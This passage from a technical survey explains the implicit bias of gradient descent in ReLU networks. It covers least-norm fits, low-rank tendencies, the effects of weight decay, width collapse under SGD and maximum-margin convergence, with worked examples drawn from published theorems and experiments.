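A single ReLU neuron outputs max(0, w·x). The number w·x is the pre-activation, and an example is active when its pre-activation is positive. Fitting the first example still requires w₁ = 1. The second has target 0, so its pre-activation can be zero or negative, which requires only w₂ ≤ 1. The perfect fits form a half-line, and the one with the smallest norm is (1, 0), with norm 1 instead of √2.

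Gradient flow from zero finds (1, 0) if we take the ReLU's derivative at zero to be positive. The derivative is undefined there, and the neuron can't start to learn otherwise. The first example moves w in the direction (1, 0), which immediately makes the second pre-activation negative. The second example then contributes nothing to the gradient, so w₂ stays at zero. The least-norm rule therefore holds here if the norm is minimized over the ReLU neuron's fits rather than the linear model's.

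The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, gives the same result as the linear model. It outputs 0 only when the pre-activation is 0, so its only perfect fit is again (1, 1). *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves the general statement for a single neuron with any strictly monotonic activation. Such a function takes each value at most once, so each target determines the pre-activation, and the perfect fits are again the solutions of linear equations. The span argument then applies unchanged, so if training converges to a perfect fit, that fit is the one closest to the starting weights.

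A short run could hide this difference. With a slope of 0.01, gradient flow first moves almost to (1, 0), where the loss is only 0.00005. The second weight then climbs toward 1 at a rate proportional to the square of the slope. It takes about 7,000 units of time to get halfway, while the first weight takes less than one. An experimenter who stopped at a loss of 0.0001 would see the leaky ReLU neuron end up close to the ReLU solution.

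### No function of the weights works for every dataset

Gradient flow on a ReLU neuron does not always find the least-norm fit. Vardi and Shamir's counterexample has three inputs in three dimensions:

```
Input         Target
(3, -1, 0)      16
(4,  2, 0)      18
(0,  g, g)       0
```

For every g ≥ 0, all the points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 are perfect fits, and (5, −1, 0) has the smallest norm. Gradient flow from zero ends at a point of this form, but s depends on g:

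| g | s at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.1 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.2 |

The cause is the third example, which is active for only part of the run. At first, the first two examples push w in the direction (120, 20, 0). This makes w₂ positive, so for g > 0 the third example becomes active. Its output is then too high, and correcting it pushes w₃ below zero. Later w₂ falls toward −1 and the third example becomes inactive. After that, w₃ stops changing, because the first two inputs have a zero in the third coordinate.

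Vardi and Shamir used this construction to derive a much stronger result. Suppose a function R of the weights describes the implicit bias, meaning that whenever gradient flow from zero reaches a perfect fit, that fit minimises R among all perfect fits. Then R must take the same value at every nonzero w, so minimising R cannot select one nonzero fit over another.

The end points of the runs with g = 0 and g = 1 each fit both datasets. The flow reaches the first on one dataset and the second on the other, so neither can have a lower R than the other. Rotating the inputs rotates the whole path, and multiplying the targets by a constant multiplies the end point by it. R must therefore stay the same whenever a vector moves at right angles to itself by a fixed fraction of its length. Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common point by such moves, so R depends only on length. Each move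 also lengthens the vector by a fixed factor, so repeated moves give the same R at lengths that grow without limit. Because the least-norm fit also minimises R along the half-line, R must also have this value at the lengths in between.

The theorem excludes an exact rule that depends on the weights alone and holds on all datasets. It does not exclude rules that also depend on the data. Without further restriction, such a rule always exists, since one can define R as 0 at the point that training reaches and 1 everywhere else. Vardi and Shamir suggested looking for a rule that depends on the data in some simple way.

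They also proved that an approximate rule holds. For any activation that never decreases, the distance from w to any perfect fit w* cannot grow during gradient flow, because

d/dt ½‖w − w*‖² = −Σ (σ(w·x_i) − σ(w*·x_i)) σ′(w·x_i) (w·x_i − w*·x_i),

where σ is the activation, and the two differences in each term never have opposite signs. If training starts at zero and reaches a perfect fit, its end point is therefore no farther from w* than zero is. Its norm is then at most 2‖w*‖. Taking w* to be the least-norm fit shows that the ReLU neuron ends within a factor of 2 of the minimum norm.

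In the counterexample, the end point's norm is much closer to the minimum than that. Even for g = 5, it exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1%, because a small displacement perpendicular to a vector hardly changes its length. The displacement is about 4% of the norm, so comparing the weights would reveal it, but someone who compared only the norms could easily conclude that the two solutions agree.

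For a neuron with a trained output weight v, which computes v max(0, w·x), the corresponding result depends on an assumption that was tested numerically. Gradient flow keeps v² − ‖w‖² constant, so in the limit of vanishing initialization, training ends with v equal to ‖w‖. Vardi and Shamir showed that if s again has a negative limit for g = 5 as the initialization shrinks, no function of the weights can express any bias beyond this balance. They tested the assumption using gradient descent with a step size of 10⁻⁵, from starting values of v between 1 and 10⁻⁵, until the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁵. The runs supported the assumption but did not prove it, so the result remains conditional, unlike the single-neuron theorem.

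### Orthogonal inputs

The counterexample needs correlated inputs. Its third example becomes active only because the steps that fit the other two raise its pre-activation. If the inputs are orthogonal, a step that fits one example doesn't change the pre-activations of the others.

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved a minimum-norm result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and both layers trained. If the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow converges to zero loss. As the starting weights shrink to zero, the end point tends to a perfect fit whose weights, taken together, have the smallest possible norm. The result requires that the inputs are orthogonal, that no target is zero, and that each neuron's output weight starts with the same size as its input weight vector. At least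 one neuron with a positive output weight must start active on every input with a positive target, and at least one with a negative output weight on every input with a negative target. The proof also excludes the case where the squares of the positive targets and the squares of the negative targets have equal sums.

The limit is equivalent to a network with two neurons, one for the positive targets and one for the negative. Sharing a neuron between examples lowers the norm. Take two orthogonal inputs of length 1, both with target 1. Fitting both examples with one neuron gives a squared norm of 2√2 (about 2.83), while using a separate neuron for each gives a total of 4. On orthogonal data, a neuron that is inactive on an example can never become active on it, so if no neuron starts active on both examples, training has to end at a squared norm of 4.

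This makes the condition on the starting neurons hard to meet. With 50 positive targets, a random neuron has a positive output weight and is active on all 50 of those examples with probability 2⁻⁵¹, so we would expect to need about 2 × 10¹⁵ neurons to find one. Reaching zero loss takes far fewer neurons. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, proved that a number proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples is enough when the inputs are nearly orthogonal and each output weight starts at least as large as its neuron's input weights. For 100 examples and a 1% chance of failure, their bound is 37 neurons. They did not determine which perfect fit such a network reaches, but on exactly orthogonal data the condition of Boursier and colleagues is necessary for least norm. So a network of practical width can fit orthogonal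 data perfectly and still end above the minimum norm.

Boursier and colleagues also trained 60 neurons on two points, with a constant second coordinate as a bias: (−0.5, 1) with target −1 and (2, 1) with target 1. These inputs are orthogonal. A straight line, 0.8x − 0.6, passes through both points, and earlier work had conjectured that a network learns a linear function when one fits. The trained network instead had two kinks. The least-norm solution is

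f(x) = max(0, 0.4x + 0.2) − max(0, 0.8 − 0.4x).

The function has kinks exactly at the two training inputs, −0.5 and 2. It coincides with the straight line between them, and its slope outside them is only 0.4. A comparison with the linear prediction would therefore show perfect agreement on test points between the training inputs and an error that grows with distance outside them.

Boursier and colleagues expected the minimum-norm result to hold beyond orthogonal data, except in some degenerate cases. They noted that their proof extends to inputs whose inner products are about as small as the starting weights. But the starting weights must shrink exponentially as the number of examples grows, while the inner products of random unit vectors shrink only like 1/√d in d dimensions, so the extension helps little with random data.

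### Random inputs in many dimensions

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* covers random inputs directly, with a simpler network and a more restricted start. The theorem for a single neuron with a positive output has these conditions:

- The n inputs are independent random vectors with mean zero. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, whose sum is ‖λ‖₁, and after rotation and rescaling their coordinates are independent with light tails.
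- The targets can be arbitrary, as long as their sizes lie between two positive numbers y_min and y_max.
- The dimension is high. If all the eigenvalues are equal, d must be at least C₀²n²(y_max/y_min)² and at least C₀n^1.5(y_max/y_min), where C₀ is a sufficiently large constant.
- All the pre-activations start small and positive.
- The step size is a constant fraction of 1/‖λ‖₁, with a lower limit as well as an upper one.

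A neuron with a positive output cannot fit a negative target, so its best output on those examples is zero. With high probability, the first step makes every example with a negative target inactive, and these examples stay inactive while those with positive targets stay active. Training then becomes linear regression on the examples with positive targets, and it ends at the fit closest to the weights after the first step. The distance from this fit to the least-norm ReLU fit is bounded above and below by constant multiples of √(n₋/‖λ‖₁), where n₋ is the number of negative targets. If all the targets are positive, the distance is zero. A network with one positive and one negative neuron behaves the same way, with each neuron fitting the targets of its own sign.

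When a fixed share of the targets is negative, the gap is of order √(n/‖λ‖₁). For isotropic inputs with variance 1 in each coordinate, ‖λ‖₁ equals d. With n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, the gap is √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01, up to constants. Even this dimension meets the conditions only if C₀ is at most 10, assuming all the targets have the same absolute value.

A distance of 0.01 seems to make the least-norm prediction almost exact, but the least-norm fit is itself about that small. Suppose that the 100 inputs are exactly orthogonal with squared length 1,000,000, that half the targets are 1 and half are −1, and that the step size is 0.5/‖λ‖₁. If the starting pre-activations are negligible, the first step moves each one halfway to its target. The negative examples then freeze at −0.5, while the positive ones go on to 1. This gives the middle row of the table:

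| Weights | Pre-activation, target 1 | Pre-activation, target −1 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-norm ReLU fit | 1 | 0 | 0.0071 |
| Trained ReLU neuron | 1 | −0.5 | 0.0079 |
| Least-norm linear fit | 1 | −1 | 0.0100 |

The trained neuron is 0.0035 away from the least-norm ReLU fit, a distance equal to half that fit's norm. It is equally far from the linear fit, which also matches the negative targets. An experimenter who accepted an error of 0.01 would confirm both predictions. The absolute distance also depends on the units. Dividing all the inputs by 1,000 would make every weight vector and every distance 1,000 times larger, so 0.0035 would become 3.5.

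The outputs would hardly help to distinguish the two ReLU solutions. The solutions agree on every training example, because the ReLU turns both 0 and −0.5 into 0. On a new random input of the same kind, their pre-activations typically differ by only about 0.0035, compared with targets of size 1. Both solutions and the linear fit output almost zero on such inputs, because a new random input is nearly orthogonal to all the training inputs. None of the three makes useful predictions there, so their test errors are almost identical, and this agreement is weak evidence about which solution training selects.

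This calculation also explains why the gap does not contradict the theorem of Boursier and colleagues. The calculation uses exactly orthogonal inputs, so the gap comes from the finite first step and not from correlations. Under gradient flow, the pre-activation of a negative example would fall to zero and stop there, and the neuron would end at the least-norm ReLU fit. The newer theorem does not cover gradient flow because it requires a minimum step size.

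### Simulations outside the conditions

The simulated gaps for a single neuron agreed closely with the predicted order. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* also includes runs with 10 Gaussian inputs that illustrate the other results and test what happens when their conditions fail. In a run with 2,000 dimensions, one positive and one negative neuron, and an all-positive start, the examples separated after the first step, as predicted. The target sizes in this run were random numbers between 0.1 and 1. The dimension condition would require the largest to be less than about 4.5 times the smallest. Such targets often violate this requirement, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

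The starting weights mattered more. When they were random, some examples began inactive for the neuron that should have fitted them and stayed inactive, and training never reached zero loss. A proof for two examples with positive targets shows how this happens. If one pre-activation starts slightly negative, the other starts positive by the same amount, and the inputs have a small negative inner product, a single neuron never becomes active on the first example. The least-norm rule does not apply to such a run because the run never fits the data perfectly. With four neurons, two of each sign, even some examples that started active became inactive.

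Lowering the dimension also changed the outcome. With 50 dimensions and a random start, a single neuron ended at the least-norm linear fit to some subset of the examples, with negative targets replaced by zero. The subset depended on the start, so the data alone did not determine the result. With 15 dimensions, even an all-positive start no longer produced a clean separation, because the inputs were correlated enough that a step on one example could switch the neuron on or off for others. The same mechanism moves the end point in Vardi and Shamir's three-input example, and tests on nearly orthogonal data would not reveal it.

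## Low-rank weights: what changes when ReLU is added

Linear networks tend toward low rank in at least two settings. Under the square loss, a linear network trained from small initial weights tends to fit the data with weight matrices whose product has low rank, as in greedy low-rank learning. If the network has a single output, the product is one row, so its rank cannot exceed 1, and only the ranks of the individual layers are in question. For this case, Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, showed that every weight matrix divided by its norm approaches a matrix of rank 1. Their result holds for losses such as the logistic and exponential loss, on data that a linear classifier can separate.

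### Why the layers of a linear network align

The proof uses a quantity that gradient flow conserves. The gradients of neighbouring layers share most of their factors, and it follows that W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} and W_kW_kᵀ always change at the same rate. The difference

W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ

therefore keeps its starting value. If that value is zero for every pair of neighbouring layers, all the layers have the same nonzero singular values. The last layer of a one-output network is a single row, which has only one nonzero singular value, so every layer has rank 1. The main output direction of each layer also coincides with the main input direction of the next. Ji and Telgarsky call this alignment.

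From an ordinary start the difference is not zero, but it stays fixed while the weights grow. Ji and Telgarsky derive the bound

‖W_k‖_F² − ‖W_k‖₂² ≤ D,

where ‖W_k‖₂ is the largest singular value and D depends only on the starting weights. The left side is the sum of the squares of all the other singular values, so the stable rank is at most 1 + D/‖W_k‖₂². With D = 1 and a largest singular value of 10, that is 1.01. The other singular values don't have to shrink. They become negligible only because the largest one goes to infinity.

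The weights do go to infinity if the starting point is not stationary and its loss is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero. Without the condition on the loss, training can fail. Suppose the output is w₁·w₂ for two weight vectors and the loss is exp(−w₁·w₂). If training starts with w₁ = −w₂, the two vectors stay opposite and the loss never falls below 1. Ji and Telgarsky also proved the result for gradient descent with the logistic loss, using step sizes that shrink as the weights grow.

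The conservation law does not depend on the loss, so the bound also holds for the square loss. With the square loss, the weights usually stay finite, and the stable rank ends close to 1 only if D is small, for example because the starting weights were small.

### Two inputs and two ReLU neurons

In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2023) looked for the same tendency in a ReLU network that computes Vσ(Wx), where V and W are 2 × 2 matrices and σ applies the ReLU to each coordinate. Each row of W is the weight vector of one neuron. The network trains on two examples with the square loss. The two targets are linearly independent, so V must have rank 2 to fit them, and only W could have lower rank.

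For example, take the inputs x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear network needs a rank-2 W to fit these examples, but with ReLU, rank 1 is enough. If the rows of W are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, the first neuron's pre-activations are 1.5 and −1.5, and the second's are −1.5 and 1.5. Each neuron is active on exactly one example, so V only has to divide by 1.5. Timor and colleagues proved that a rank-1 fit of this kind exists for any two inputs that point in different directions.

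Gradient flow does not find it. Their theorem assumes that the inputs and targets have length 1 and that the angle between the inputs is strictly between 90 and 180 degrees. The starting weights must be small, but they don't have to approach zero. At 120 degrees, it is enough for the rows of W to start shorter than 0.43 and the columns of V to start shorter than 0.5. If gradient flow then converges to zero loss, W has rank 2.

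Suppose, for contradiction, that W ends with rank 1. Each neuron must be active on some example, or the network could not produce two independent outputs, so the two rows are nonzero multiples of each other. If they pointed the same way, the neurons' activations would be proportional, and the network would again lack a second independent output. The rows must therefore point in opposite directions, with each neuron active on a different input. But a neuron active only on x₁ receives gradients only from x₁, and these move its row parallel to x₁. Because ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² is conserved for each neuron, both rows must also grow well beyond their starting length. The first row therefore ends too close to the direction of x₁, and the second too close to that of x₂, for the two to be opposite.

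The theorem's angle condition holds for half of all random pairs, because the angle between two random directions in the plane is uniformly distributed between 0 and 180 degrees. The theorem does not cover the other half.

A matrix of rank 2 can still be close to rank 1, so Timor and colleagues proved a further result for networks in which V starts at zero and the rows of W start in random directions. With probability at least 2(φ/360)², where φ is the angle between the inputs in degrees, training reaches zero loss with both rows longer than 0.86 and the angle between them bounded away from 0 and 180 degrees. This bound is the probability that each neuron starts active on only one input, with a different input for each neuron. It is 22% for the example and between 12.5% and 50% for all angles the theorem covers.

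How far the result is from rank 1 depends on φ. In these runs, the rows of W approach x₁ and x₂ as the starting weights shrink, which gives a stable rank of 2/(1 + |cos φ|):

| Angle between the inputs | Stable rank of W |
|---|---|
| 91° | 1.97 |
| 120° | 1.33 |
| 150° | 1.07 |
| 170° | 1.01 |

For nearly opposite inputs, W has rank 2 but is almost indistinguishable from a rank-1 matrix.

Timor and colleagues ran their experiment at the other end of this range, with inputs (1, 0.99) and (−1, 0.99), which are about 90.6 degrees apart, scaled to length 1. The rows of W and the columns of V started as random vectors of length 0.0001, and gradient descent ran for 3 million steps of size 0.0001. Of 288 runs, 79 reached a loss below 0.0001, and all 79 ended with matrices of rank 2 whose stable rank was well above 1. This suggests that the outcome is much more common than the theorem guarantees.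 But the experiment used only one dataset, and the stable rank should be close to its maximum of 2 at the angle between those inputs.

The other 209 runs never fitted the data, so they provide no evidence about which fit training tends to reach. Many probably failed because one neuron started inactive on both inputs and never moved, and the other neuron cannot fit two independent targets alone. At this angle, about 44% of random starts contain at least one such dead neuron.

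### Where the conservation law fails

The example also shows which part of the linear argument breaks down. As the starting weights shrink, the rows of W approach x₁ and x₂, and the columns of V approach the two targets. The matrices that a linear network would keep equal are then

```
         WWᵀ                  VᵀV

    1.0    -0.5           1.0    0.0
   -0.5     1.0           0.0    1.0
```

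The diagonal entries agree, but the off-diagonal entries do not. *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) explains why. Each diagonal entry compares the incoming and outgoing weights of a single neuron, and gradient flow conserves their difference even with ReLU. Each off-diagonal entry involves a pair of neurons, and the difference is conserved only if both neurons are active on the same training examples, which is not the case here.

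Linear layers are active on every example, so the argument still works if a ReLU network ends in several of them. Le and Jegelka proved that these last layers, divided by their norms, converge to rank 1, and that neighbouring layers align. The network must have one output, the norms of the linear layers must go to infinity, and the signs of all weights must eventually stop changing. For fully connected networks trained with the logistic loss on linearly separable data, the result holds if the initial loss is below the loss of the zero function and the limiting direction of the weights has no zero entries.

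Most ReLU networks have only one linear layer after the last activation. If that layer has a single output, its weight matrix has one row, so its rank is already 1 before training. The theorem therefore adds information only for networks with extra linear layers at the end, and it does not cover the ReLU layers below them. For linear convolutions and linear residual blocks, Le and Jegelka proved weaker bounds that allow a rank above 1.

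### Small norm and low rank in deep networks

In the 120-degree example, low norm and low rank conflict. Gradient flow approaches a fit with a squared norm of 4, counting the weights in both layers. The lowest squared norm for a rank-1 fit is about 4.62, because each neuron points 30 degrees away from its input and needs larger weights to produce the same output.

In very deep networks the conflict mostly disappears. Timor and colleagues consider data with non-negative targets, in which some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1. Suppose that a ReLU network with k layers fits the data, and that no layer has a Frobenius norm above B. Now take networks with K layers, where K is larger than k, and at least the same width. In the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm, the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm, averaged over the layers, is at least

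(1/B)^(k/K).

A ratio of 1 means rank 1. With k = 3 and B = 5, the bound is 0.45 for 6 layers, 0.85 for 30 and 0.98 for 300.

The proof compares the layers' average largest singular value with their average Frobenius norm. The network maps an input of length at most 1 to an output of at least 1, so the product of the largest singular values is at least 1, and therefore so is their average. To bound the Frobenius norms, the proof extends the k-layer network to K layers. The k-layer network outputs a non-negative number, which a ReLU leaves unchanged, so each extra layer needs only a single weight of 1. The product of all the Frobenius norms is then at most B^k. Rescaling the layers to have equal norms makes each norm at most B^(k/K), and the average Frobenius norm in the smallest-norm network is no larger than that.

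Because the bound is on an average, a few layers can be exceptions. In the example with k = 3 and B = 5, the gaps between the ratios and 1 add up to less than k log B, about 4.8, at any depth. The bound therefore allows four layers of very high rank in a 300-layer network, as long as nearly all the others have rank 1.

For classifiers with labels +1 and −1, Timor and colleagues proved a similar bound for the smallest-norm network that attains a margin of 1. As the depth grows, the bound on the average ratio approaches 1/√2, which corresponds to a stable rank of 2. The weaker limit makes sense because carrying a number of either sign through a ReLU layer takes two neurons, one for max(0, z) and one for max(0, −z).

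Both results describe optimal networks, which training may not find. Gradient flow on the square loss is not known to tend toward the smallest norm in deep ReLU networks in general. With the logistic loss, Lyu and Li's margin theorem guarantees only a KKT point of the max-margin problem.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies how a deep network with tiny starting weights escapes the stationary point at zero. Along directions in which the loss falls fast enough for the network to escape, the activations of most layers on the training data form an approximately rank-1 matrix, and the approximation improves with depth. This low-rank bias arises without any penalty, but the result covers only the first escape, and later phases of training can raise the rank.

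*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes the implicit bias of shallow ReLU networks in regression as still largely an open question. It gives a precise answer for two-layer networks of moderate width when the inputs are orthogonal.

### Trained networks and weight decay

Experiments on practical networks seem more favourable to low rank. Timor and colleagues cite several compression studies in which replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations reduced accuracy only slightly. Ji and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, a convolutional network with ReLU activations, on the CIFAR-10 images and measured the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm in its last three layers. The ratios were far above their minimums of 1/32, 1/64 and about 1/3, but alignment occurred only in what they call a reduced form. The minimums are also easy to exceed,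 because a matrix reaches its minimum only when all its singular values are equal. A random 4096 × 4096 Gaussian matrix, the shape of the middle layer, has a ratio of about 1/32, twice the minimum.

Even a clear finding of low rank would not show that implicit bias caused it. Practical training often uses weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step. This amounts to adding an explicit penalty to the loss, proportional to the squared weight norm. In a two-layer linear network, this penalty indirectly penalises rank, because the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a given product of the two weight matrices is twice the product's nuclear norm.

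Weight decay can lower the rank in a more mechanical way too, as Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, showed for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank at most 1, so a step on a batch of b examples adds a matrix of rank at most b. Weight decay of strength λ with learning rate μ also multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ at each step. After enough steps, the original weights have almost vanished, and what remains is mostly the sum of recent updates. If the norm of the layer settles down, the normalised weights end within ε of a matrix of rank at most

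b log(2/ε) / (2μλ).

This holds for any data and any width, but the bound is loose. Galanti and colleagues illustrated it with layers 10,000 neurons wide, batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.008. For ε = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100. With batches of 16 and weight decay of 0.0005, it would exceed 300,000, more than the maximum possible rank of any matrix in that network. With no weight decay the bound is infinite, but this doesn't prove that the bias disappears.

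Galanti and colleagues therefore tested this. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy loss for 500 passes through the data, varying one setting at a time. Stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches all lowered the average rank. Without weight decay, the batch size hardly affected the rank. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers and a small vision transformer behaved similarly. They concluded that weight decay is necessary for a noticeable low-rank bias.

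That conclusion depends on how they measured rank. They counted the singular values larger than 0.001 times the largest one. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 500 of 0.01 has a rank of 501 by this count, but a stable rank of 1.05. The alignment theorem for linear networks predicts matrices like this, where the smaller singular values persist while the largest one grows. The count would fall to 1 only if the largest singular value became 1,000 times the others, and with the logistic loss the largest grows no faster than the logarithm of the training time. The experiments show that SGD without weight decay does not remove small singular values, but they cannot exclude a bias toward low stable rank.

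Chen, Yi and Yang (2024, *Towards Better Generalization*) also found in regression and classification experiments that low rank required weight decay. Their theorem is less informative. It covers two-layer ReLU networks with one output and assumes that, at the end of training, the gradient is almost zero on every possible batch of a given size. The first weight matrix is then close to a matrix of rank at most 2, or rank 1 if the weight decay strength is constant.

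Suppose that the decay is constant and the batch gradients are exactly zero. Swapping one example in a batch for another then leaves the gradient unchanged, so every example contributes the same matrix to it, and the weight matrix is a multiple of that matrix. Each contribution has rank at most 1, so the weight matrix does too. But the rows of each contribution are multiples of that example's input. If two inputs are not multiples of each other, their contributions can be equal only if both are zero, and then the weight matrix is also zero. Allowing small nonzero gradients does not improve the result much, because if two of the inputs are orthogonal, the theorem's upper bound on the distance to rank 1 is always at least 70% of the norm of the weight matrix.

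*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) measures the stable rank instead of counting singular values. Its theory predicts that the average stable rank falls as weight decay increases, however well the network fits the data. In its experiments, the weights moved toward low rank even in networks with few layers and many classification errors. Low rank alone is therefore not evidence that training favors one perfect fit over another, because it also appears in networks that misclassify their training data.

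Some proofs of low rank do not rely on weight decay. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) cites earlier results in which the stable rank of the first layer stays bounded when two-layer ReLU and leaky-ReLU classifiers are trained on nearly orthogonal inputs. These results show that a ReLU network can have an implicit bias toward low stable rank, but they cover only this special kind of data.

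### Width collapse under SGD

A network can also become simpler because many of its neurons become copies of one another. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) proved a result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks trained on regression using SGD with weight decay and added random noise, in the limit of infinite width and long training. As the noise then goes to zero, the neurons' input weights and biases line up along a finite number of directions, provided the distribution of weights converges. Neurons with the same direction act as a single neuron, so Liang and colleagues call this effective width collapse.

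The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the division that leaves one group empty. For nine points in the plane, with no three on a line, P is 37 and the bound is 73. For 100 such points the bound is 9,901, which already exceeds the width of many real networks.

In the experiments, the collapse was much tighter. Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on nine points in the plane for 2 million steps, with weight decay of 0.01 and no added noise. Apart from those with negligible weights, the neurons formed a few clusters, and the directions within a cluster differed by at most about 0.045 degrees.

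Width collapse limits the rank of the first weight matrix only if the neurons collapse to fewer directions than there are input dimensions. In the 120-degree example, a wide network could collapse to two directions, x₁ and x₂, and its first weight matrix would still have rank 2, the highest possible for inputs in the plane.

Weight decay is also a confound here. The proof requires it to stay above zero, although any positive strength gives the same bound on the number of directions. The nine-point experiment also used weight decay, so it cannot separate the effect of SGD from that of the penalty. Boursier and colleagues proved that, for orthogonal inputs, the width collapses to two neurons in the limit without weight decay, but under much stricter conditions.

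## Maximum margin: what carries over from linear classifiers to ReLU networks

On separable data, gradient descent with the logistic loss drives a linear classifier towards the direction with the largest normalised margin, whatever the starting weights. Part of this result also holds for ReLU networks.

### Why the nearest examples determine the direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the linear result. To see why it holds, take the exponential loss and multiply each input by its label, so that an example is classified correctly when w·x is positive. Gradient flow then follows

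dw/dt = Σ exp(−w·x_i) x_i.

Each example moves w in the example's own direction, scaled by a factor that shrinks exponentially as its output grows. Multiplied by their labels, the two examples from the first section, (1, 2) with label +1 and (0, −3) with label −1, become (1, 2) and (0, 3). When w points in the direction (1, 2), their outputs are in the ratio 5 to 6. At outputs of 5 and 6, the factor for (0, 3) is 37% of the factor for (1, 2). At outputs of 50 and 60, it is less than 0.005%.

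Late in training, almost all of the gradient therefore comes from the examples with the smallest output, known as support vectors. Since the weights grow without bound, these late contributions eventually outweigh the starting weights and the early updates. The limiting direction must be a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the KKT condition for minimising ‖w‖ while keeping every output at least 1. For a linear classifier that problem is convex, so the KKT point is the optimum and has the largest margin. Here only (1, 2) is a support vector, so the weights converge to the direction (1, 2).

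The rate follows from the same formula. Let ŵ be the solution of the minimisation problem. When w is g times ŵ, the support vectors have output g and the gradient shrinks like exp(−g), so g grows like log t. The full theorem is

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows at most like log log t for the rest. It covers gradient descent with any sufficiently small constant step size, for the logistic loss and other smooth losses with an exponential tail. This accounts for the slow rate mentioned in the first section: the loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction generally falls only like 1/log t.

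An error that falls as 1/log t halves only when t is squared, for example from 10,000 to 100,000,000 steps. In the two-example problem, suppose that w still has a component of length 1 perpendicular to (1, 2) after the influence of (0, 3) has faded. Under gradient flow, w is about 12 degrees from its limiting direction at t = 10,000 and about 6 degrees from it at t = 100,000,000. Over the same period, the loss falls by a factor of 10,000.

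A classifier may not need to get close to the limit to predict well. Vardi cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that gradient descent reaches a large enough margin on enough of the examples much earlier. If the model has a bias term b, the limit also differs slightly from the standard maximum-margin classifier, because training minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard problem does not penalise b.

### A convolutional network trained for 4,000 epochs

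Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy loss, momentum, a constant learning rate and no explicit penalty. The table shows the norm of the last layer's weights, and an epoch is one pass through the data.

| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
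| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls, and the linear theory explains how both can happen. If the limiting classifier gets a validation example wrong, the loss on that example grows as log t, along with the size of the weights. The number of errors depends only on the direction of the weights, so it can fall at the same time. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

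The norm also grows as the linear theory predicts. It increases by 6.7 between epochs 50 and 400 and by 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000. Under logarithmic growth, the second increase would be 1.11 times the first, and the measured ratio is 1.08.

Neither observation tests whether the network approaches a maximum margin. If a classifier misclassifies some validation examples and its weights grow in any fixed direction, its validation loss eventually rises in the same way. The table contains no margins, and nobody knows the maximum margin for this network. The falling validation error is weak evidence too. Most of the fall, from 12.4% to 9.1%, happened before the network fitted all its training data. After epoch 400 the error fell by only another 0.2 percentage points, and this was a single run in which the error had risen by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200.

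The linear theorem does not apply to this network because all its layers train. Soudry and colleagues proved a result for ReLU networks in which only one layer trains. If the loss goes to zero and every ReLU eventually stops switching between active and inactive, the output becomes linear in the trained weights. The direction of those weights then converges to the maximum-margin direction for that layer.

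### Lyu and Li's theorem

Lyu and Li allowed all the layers to train. Their theorem for gradient flow makes four assumptions:

- The output is a sufficiently regular function of the weights. Almost all networks satisfy this, including ReLU networks.
- The network is homogeneous of some order L.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do.
- At some point in training, the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. For the exponential loss, summed over the examples, any value below 1 is enough.

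From that point on, the proof follows a smoothed version of the normalised margin,

log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L.

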